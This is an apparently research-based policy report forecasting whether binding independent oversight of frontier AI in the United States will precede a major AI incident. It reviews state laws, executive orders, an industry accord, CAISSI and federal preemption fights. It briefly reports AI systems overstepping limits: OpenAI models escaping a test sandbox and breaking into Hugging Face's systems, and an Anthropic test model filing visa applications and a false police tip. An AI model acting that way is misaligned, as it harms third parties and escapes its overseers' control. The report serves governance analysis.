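# Will Independent Oversight of Frontier AI Come Before a Major AI Incident?

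## What exactly is being forecast?

This report forecasts whether independent oversight of frontier AI will come before a major AI incident. Independent oversight means that an outside body checks the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them, under a law the companies must obey. The companies neither control this body nor can dismiss it. A major AI incident is a single event that causes mass casualties or very large damage and in which an AI system played a material part. Either could happen in any year, and neither is certain to happen.

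People ask this question because of how other dangerous industries came under supervision. Cars, aircraft and food often face stricter outside scrutiny than AI does, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that in many cases this scrutiny began only after a major disaster. The paper argues that AI needs more foresight. If AI follows the older pattern, a major incident will come first and prompt the law. While an incident can bring about oversight, effective oversight also makes an incident less likely, though still possible.

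### Frontier AI, audits and licences

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as any general-purpose model or system that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of capability tests, so the frontier moves as the best models improve. A developer is a company that trains such a model from scratch or greatly extends one, not one that only builds a product on somebody else's model. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), instead defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. The text that the legislation database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer", which has heavier duties under the law, must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

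As Brundage and colleagues say, capability is more directly related to risk than the number of training operations is. But a law needs a threshold that companies can apply in advance, and a company can estimate its operations before training begins. The threshold will become outdated, and the California Department of Technology has to reassess the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

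An evaluation measures something about a model or its maker, such as how well the model can find security holes in software. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used. In an audit, which can include both, a qualified party systematically examines a company's records, technology and practices and gives assurance that its statements are true or that it meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of frontier developers on four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. An auditor at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, which nobody can yet do.

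A licence determines whether a company may proceed, whereas an audit produces findings. Licensing is a form of approval regulation, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defines as requiring the government to clear a product before a company develops, produces or markets it. For AI, approval could be required before training, before the release of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), or before customers get access. The American precedents are aircraft certification and drug approval.

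### Five tests for independent oversight

People use "oversight" for anything from a published safety policy to a licensing board, so a forecast needs tests for what counts. Five are enough: the arrangement is legally binding; the checker is independent of the developer; the checker has access to the models; someone can delay or stop a model; and the arrangement is in force, not merely enacted.

Most outside checking of AI in the United States does not meet the requirement of binding law. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines proposals for private bodies that a government would license or approve to check AI. It reports that outside evaluations now typically happen when a developer opts in or pays for them, and that the developer controls the terms either way. In September 2026 Anthropic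 and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their labs with privileges like those of employees, but they can withdraw that promise. California's SB 813, passed the same month, creates an official status for independent verification organisations but does not require developers to use one.

An evaluator can be outside the company and still depend on it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) requires evaluators, at a minimum, to keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid both large commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods for people who move between the industry and its auditors, and standard contract terms so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Funding is awkward because the obvious party to pay for an audit is the company being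 audited. An auditor can be paid by the developer and still be independent, but not if the developer can dismiss it over an unwelcome finding. Embedded evaluators have already faced a version of this problem, with Kalkar and colleagues reporting tensions over what the evaluators may publish.

Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send a model queries and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as its intermediate reasoning, and white-box access adds the weights, architecture and training data. Black-box access is the most common kind, but it is not enough for many rigorous audits. Auditing the company as well as the model may also require versions of the model with minimal safeguards, logs of computing use, board minutes and interviews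 with staff. Evaluators can get good access without a law that requires it. After a breach by OpenAI's models in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days working on OpenAI's premises and reported what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had consented to their being there, so the arrangement does well on access but fails on binding law.

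To count as an inspector rather than an observer, a body must have the power to delay or stop a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how a government might gain this power in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs. Later they would submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, much as the builders of nuclear power plants do. Eventually they might have to wait for a regulator's approval, as companies do for rocket launches. Requiring approval would meet the test, as would an emergency power to halt a model already in use, but requiring only notification would not. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with its own safety framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. The prospect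 of a penalty may make a company careful, but the law gives no official the power to delay or stop a model.

The last test is the easiest to overlook, because a law's requirements can take effect long after it is enacted. Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026 and requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risk, but the audits start in 2028. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The enacted law doesn't require audits. Even after a state bill is signed, legislators can amend it, courts can strike it down, and Congress can preempt it (override it with federal law) before its requirements take effect.

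### Independence from the president

A regulator can be independent of AI developers and still answer to a politician who favours them or bears one of them a grudge. In the United States, Congress has lost most of its power to shield regulators from such politicians. President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without citing inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, the only grounds the law allowed. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this restriction was unconstitutional. It reasoned that the commission exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues on behalf of the United States, and that the president must be able to remove at will those who exercise such power. The Court left room for protecting officials who hold no executive power, and did not settle the position of the Federal Reserve.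 The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, expects the ruling to apply to other commissions that hold executive power.

A federal body that could stop an AI model would almost certainly hold executive power in this sense, and the president could dismiss its head. If freedom from the president were a sixth test, nearly every conceivable federal regulator with real authority would fail it, and constitutional law would settle the forecast regardless of politics. It therefore makes more sense to score the five tests and record separately who can fire the officials. The ruling concerns the federal executive, so it does not cover state and foreign regulators. Private verification organisations are a mixed case. The president cannot dismiss their staff, but under the FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026, they would need a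 licence from the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss.

### Three thresholds for an incident

Definitions of an AI incident vary at least as much. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts alleged near misses. The European Union's AI Act mainly covers harm that has happened, but a single death is enough for a "serious incident". Both thresholds are far below what people mean by a disaster, so a forecast needs higher ones.

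The lowest threshold worth using for a major incident is a serious breach without casualties, in which AI agents break into computers they have no permission to enter, without any human directing them to. The definition excludes human-directed breaches because otherwise AI-assisted spying by states would count. OpenAI's models crossed this threshold in July 2026, when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called this a "warning shot", the common term for an AI incident short of catastrophe that might prompt society to act.

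California's SB 53 supplies the middle line, in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The harm has to pass one of two marks: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damaged or lost to a value above $1 billion. It must arise from a single incident, and the developer's work on the model, or its use or release, must contribute materially. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

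- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The statute leaves out risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and lawful activity of the federal government.

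Fifty-one serious injuries would meet the threshold even if nobody died. Property includes intangible property, so a purely digital attack could also qualify. A cyberattack that a criminal gang directs with a model's help probably would not, however much it cost, because a human was in charge. The statute defines a catastrophic risk, which developers must assess in advance, but a forecast needs an event. SB 53's "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the state within 15 days of discovery, include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

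The figure of 50 is arbitrary. An early draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, and an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set it at 100 or more. Any such threshold excludes some serious harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a breach that does documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but meets neither of California's thresholds. The paper also criticizes the words "single incident" because they exclude harm that builds up. One of its test cases is a flood of non-consensual deepfake images, about 6,700 an hour at its peak, in which each image is a small case but the total is severe. Because such harm is not a single event, it can never count as the incident that comes before oversight, however large it grows.

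The highest threshold is a mass-casualty event. A workable definition is at least 100 deaths in one event to which a frontier model materially contributed, not counting injuries or financial losses. It also has to exclude acts of war, or AI-assisted targeting might settle the question in a way nobody asking it has in mind. "Major incident" covers the California and mass-casualty thresholds, but not the breach.

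### How the answer changes

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide when a forecasting question counts as answered. For this question, they must specify a kind of oversight, a kind of incident and a jurisdiction. The table covers the United States as of early December 2026. By then, no publicly known incident had reached California's threshold.

| What counts as oversight | Breach by AI agents, no casualties | California's catastrophe line | At least 100 deaths |
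|---|---|---|---|
| A transparency law in force (SB 53) | Law first, January 2026 against July 2026 | Law first | Law first |
| Compulsory outside audits in force | Incident first | Open; Illinois audits start in 2028 | Open; Illinois audits start in 2028 |
| All five tests met | Incident first | Open; no law has set a date | Open; no law has set a date |

On the lowest threshold, the incident has already come first, unless SB 53 counts as oversight. Counting it would be generous, since developers write the safety rules that SB 53 makes them follow. The Illinois audits are the closest thing to a fixed date in the cells that are still open. A catastrophe would have to happen within about 13 months to come before them, provided the law survives until then. If oversight must pass all five tests, the law gives it no head start.

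Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. The history of safety regulators and the fate of bills in Congress provide plenty of evidence for forecasting oversight, but there is very little for forecasting a major incident. A few years without an AI catastrophe are consistent with a yearly chance of either one in a thousand or one in twenty.

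## What oversight of frontier AI does the United States have now?

In early December 2026, the United States has one frontier AI law in force, two more that start to apply on 1 January 2027, and several mostly voluntary federal arrangements. None of them passes all five tests. Some gaps will close with time if nobody repeals or overrides the state laws, but others will remain until a legislature acts, most importantly the lack of power to stop a model.

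### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have similar frontier AI laws. Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws place the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state.

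SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. No official or auditor routinely checks whether a company follows its own framework, so enforcement depends on incident reports, whistleblowers (whom the law protects) and what outsiders discover. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing it, but it can comply by saying that none did.

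Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. The act applies from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also sets up an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers cannot dismiss that office, but it will rely mainly on documents they file. The legislature first passed the act with an audit requirement, but that requirement was dropped after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

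Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires a large developer to retain an independent third party to audit its compliance each year. Neither California nor New York requires this, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so even a company at the $500 million revenue threshold risks no more than about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a first violation. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties concerning frameworks and audits take effect later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. If developers have a full year to complete the first audit, the findings could come as late as the end of 2028.

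The auditor will check each company against its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center points out. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a change from companies documenting how they manage risk to companies demonstrating that their processes work as intended. An audit could catch a company that promises to test whether each model can help with bioweapons and then skips the test before a rushed release. But a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily. The auditor also needs the company's records more than access to its models, and may never get to test a model directly.

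Because the developer retains the auditor, SB 315 only partly meets the test of independence, unless some rule prevents dismissal over a bad report.

John Bailey defends the states' general approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Compulsory transparency is the right place to start, Bailey argues, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), goes as far as to call the three laws essentially a national framework. That is plausible for transparency, because a company that publishes a framework for California has published it for everybody. It is much less plausible for independent oversight, which only Illinois has begun to require. (Attempts to override such laws have been under way since 2025.)

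### The June order and the August framework

The federal government has no equivalent statute. Its main instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It required a group of agencies to do two things within 60 days.

The agencies had to develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, consults other officials and then decides whether a model is over the threshold. The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is over the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access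 for up to 30 days before an early release to "trusted partners" ahead of the public one. The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, and a developer that ignored the whole scheme would not break any law.

In late May the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical version of the order after inviting top AI executives to the signing, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, and the signed order set the limit at 30, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. If developers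 could negotiate a two-thirds cut in the time allowed for a voluntary review, they would presumably resist a compulsory one more strongly.

The order gives testers good access, at least to models from developers who take part. Government testers see the model early, and the NSA has classified knowledge of cyberattacks that a private auditor would lack. But the tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could give expert help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model under the order, although SB 53 covers that danger.

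Another problem is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and no outsider is in a position to catch errors. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as third-party assessors. These centres have the security clearances and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would add some delay, which Liu considers manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department.

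The agencies finished the framework in August but did not publish it. It was still secret in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not establish: which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the cyber tests would help attackers and let developers train models to pass. The case for keeping the rules of participation secret is less clear. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would keep the tests classified but publish the criteria for trusted partners, which suggests that the rules can be published without revealing the tests.

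### How far the administration decides releases

Formally, the government can ask to see a model but cannot block its release, though its power in practice has been less clear. In June the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies and agencies could use the latest frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves, through programmes that gave selected partners early access to models with strong hacking abilities. In the same CNBC story, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied the claim, saying that the government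 does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

Both accounts could be true. An administration that picks a model's early customers has a good deal of control over its rollout, even if it never formally approves or refuses a release. Conner calls this a de facto licensing system. The name fits if developers believe they need the government's agreement to go ahead, and they might, because the federal government is a large customer. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described technology companies pitching safety ideas to keep getting federal contracts. The same article reported lawmakers' complaints about an "ad-hoc" strategy.

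Whether this practice counts as oversight depends on which tests of oversight one applies. It is the closest thing the United States has to a power to delay a model, and somebody who cared only about whether the government can slow a dangerous release might give it considerable weight. But it has no basis in statute. Companies have no published criteria to meet and no obvious way to appeal, and the White House can drop the practice or apply it to a company it dislikes. Early access is also something companies want. The Information, in *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, described membership of the trusted partner programme as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Officials may have motives other than safety when they grant it, and without published criteria nobody outside can check.

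### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. SpaceX owns xAI and appears in its place in the December announcements. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checking. The first layer is a company's own controls, which monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. Next, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from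 the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them. The design, which will be familiar to banks and accountants, gives several people a chance to notice a failure and sends bad news to directors who did not build the model.

The accord originally set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee.

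There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The order of the dates is also odd, since the auditor arrives a month before the company must have the standards the auditor will presumably apply. The gap could be useful if auditors advise on drafting those standards, but they would later judge work that was partly their own.

Each company chooses, hires and presumably pays its own auditor. Companies in most industries pay their financial auditors too, but the law regulates those auditors' conflicts of interest, and they can lose their licences. The December commitments do not protect auditors from dismissal or set a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. They also do not require companies to publish their auditors' findings. A company could meet the deadline even if it hired a friendly auditor and showed it only a slide deck.

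A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty. The White House said the companies "will aim" to carry out the measures, as Faisal notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies and the task force will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

The administration came closer to issuing an order in October. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, 19 of them in August. Philadelphia police separately reported a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. The leaders of the task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, responded that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. They called this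 "not optional" in a statement published by Curi, Caputo and Fried in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). They named no penalty or means of enforcement. They also cited no statute, so the directive probably does not bind anyone the way SB 53's reporting duty does. Gold, in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026), nevertheless called it a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI companies.

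Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, and its vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and a Pentagon undersecretary. On 15 October it adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, as Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). New laws and rules did not come up at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). One vice chair, Emil Michael, is building a system through which companies would warn the government of breaches and other failures. If it works, officials will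 learn of incidents sooner, but they will still depend on companies to notice and report them.

### CAISSI

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small part of the Commerce Department, is the body that most resembles a federal AI inspectorate. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice since. CAISSI tests advanced models that developers agree to share, but it cannot demand a model, fine a company or hold up a release. The June order does not mention CAISSI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role.

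CAISSI is also weak for a testing body. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that it receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has since served as the centre's acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, including reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISSI tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

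The same story reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to an earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. The three would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre.

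The president could already remove the people who run CAISSI, so the centre was never strongly independent of him. But an agency at some distance from the White House can publish an awkward test result without first asking whether it suits the president's policy. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might now alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry, which would make CAISSI less independent of developers as well. Others see an advantage in the move, because staff close to the president may gain influence and perhaps a larger budget. As of early November, CAISSI had not resumed its reports. If it does, and some are unfavourable to companies on good terms with the White House, the critics' fear will look exaggerated.

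### The argument over voluntary commitments

The administration's first argument against regulation is that it would hold back the AI industry. The June order says the industry grew because the government refused to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation", and promises to work with companies so that the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly. At the signing of the accord, the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and compared the accord to a constitution. The accord does say that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations.

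The best argument on this side is speed. If the companies keep to their dates, all six will have external auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois can require any. Lawmakers would also learn from that year of practice which kinds of audit find real problems. Voluntary measures have become law before. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, other developers followed, and two years later California made such frameworks compulsory.

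Critics reply that the accord leaves the companies to police themselves. Basu wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that it formalises industry self-regulation as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. The Associated Press reported that by November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises. The accord's supporters also disagree about what comes next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

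A company is most likely to break a promise of this kind when keeping it matters most. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in a model a week before its launch, while a competitor is about to release its own. Keeping the promise would be expensive, and the company would face no legal penalty for breaking it. The public might never hear of the finding. A statute gives the company a legal reason to comply, although a $1 million fine does little to deter a company with billions in revenue.

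The federal record is less reassuring than California's. Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and more than three years later Congress has not made them binding. The commitments could become the basis for a federal law, but so far only states have turned such pledges into law.

### The instruments against the five tests

The table scores each instrument as of early December 2026. "Partly" in the second column means that the developer hires the checker or the checker's role is limited. Two rows will improve when the New York and Illinois laws take effect, but the fourth column will not improve without new action. Its only entry other than a plain "no" describes influence that the June order, under its own terms, does not make a legal power.

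| Instrument | Binding law | Independent checker | Access to models | Power to delay or stop a model | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Partly; a state office | No | No | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Partly; the developer hires the auditor | Uncertain | No | From 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
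| Order 14409 and the August framework | No | Yes; the NSA | Yes, if the developer agrees | Not in law; some influence in practice | Yes |
| White House accord | No | Partly; the developer hires the auditor | Uncertain | No | Signed; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| October reporting directive | Doubtful | No | No | No | Yes, with no stated penalty |
| CAISSI testing | No | Yes, of developers | Yes, if the developer agrees | No | Yes |

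## How has the fight over overriding state AI laws changed the odds?

The state frontier laws are the only clearly binding safety rules that American developers face, so overriding them could set independent oversight back by years. Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried to override state AI laws by statute, by executive order and in court, but they have not removed a frontier law. In 2025 they offered no federal rules in return, but by mid-2026 the leading proposal included federal audits. The fight has probably made a federal law somewhat more likely, mainly because the first attempt to override the states failed.

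### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Bullock (2026) describes the moratorium as replacing those laws with "essentially nothing".

Putting the moratorium in a budget bill made it easier to pass, because the Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to end debate. But the Senate's rules confine budget bills to provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants, which states could lose if they enforced their AI laws. According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), some Republicans objected to putting popular internet grants at risk, and some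 thought their own states already had valuable AI rules.

Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Republican dissenters argued that it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). One of them, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted certain state laws, then abandoned the deal during an all-night voting session. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium through an amendment by Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell. Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming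 99-1 Vote* that the result would let senators work together on a national framework.

The 99-1 vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz voted to remove the clause once it had no chance, and Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it, opposed the wider budget bill, as Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* notes. The collapse of the compromise in a Republican-majority Senate is more telling. The moratorium had the support of two White House technology advisers and was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

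California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier AI laws after this vote. If the moratorium had passed, it would probably have blocked enforcement of all three until 2035, and the Illinois audits would not be scheduled.

### The defence bill and the December order

Supporters tried again that autumn. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. House leaders hoped to attach it to the defence bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. Trump declared in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. House leaders dropped the plan in early December, and the defence bill became law without preemption.

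Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave federal officials several jobs:

- The Attorney General was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Secretary was to publish, within 90 days, a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
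- States on that list were to lose access to some leftover federal broadband money. Agencies were also to consider making other grants conditional on a state's agreement not to enforce its AI law while it received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

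The order also directed the president's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft could not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, which had been one of Blackburn's main concerns about the moratorium.

### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties, statutes passed by Congress, and regulations that agencies issue under those statutes override conflicting state law. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. It can send government lawyers to court against California, but it cannot release a company from California law or stop the state's Attorney General from enforcing it. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this argument since the day after the order was signed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency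 Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order itself called for working with Congress on a national standard and presented its other measures as a stopgap. The law firm Latham & Watkins predicted that the order would face legal hurdles in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (2025).

Congress, unlike the president, can pass a law that expressly overrides state laws on a subject, whether or not it puts anything in their place. Courts can also find that a federal scheme implicitly overrides a state law that conflicts with it, but Congress has not enacted such a scheme for frontier AI.

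The FTC has tried to argue that some state AI laws implicitly conflict with its general powers. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the commission is right, its theory concerns laws that change a model's answers to users, which a law requiring a company to hire an auditor does not do.

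The FCC proposal is closer to the frontier laws, which mostly impose reporting and disclosure duties. It is weak because Congress gave the FCC authority over communications, not AI models. A more serious danger is the order's suggestion that some disclosure laws violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak. If a court accepted that argument, it could strike down the duty to publish a safety framework, which the Illinois audits check companies against.

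### The task force in court

The Justice Department created the task force. On 24 April 2026, the department intervened against a state AI law for the first time, moving to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI over Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". Colorado's law was the only state law the December order had singled out. The department did not immediately say whether the case was part of the task force's work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

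The Justice Department based its case on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, not on a conflict with federal AI policy. It argued that the Colorado law violated that guarantee by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race or sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. That argument does not obviously apply to a law about catastrophic risk. The law firm Jenner & Block nevertheless wrote in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the case might be the start of an effort to achieve through litigation what Congress had refused to enact.

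No court ruled on the Colorado claim. The state, xAI and the department jointly asked to suspend the deadlines because legislators might change the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a magistrate judge then shielded alleged violations from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that the main example in the FTC's July proposal was a law that Colorado had already repealed.

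It is hard to know how much the lawsuit contributed to the repeal. Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once before the December order. But the repeal shows that a state can drop an AI law before any court requires it to.

Minnesota did not retreat when xAI sued in July over the state's ban on technology that produces fake nude images of real people, which carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law. The judge found that xAI had waited too long and faced no irreparable harm, but did not decide whether its constitutional argument was likely to succeed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI appealed the same day.

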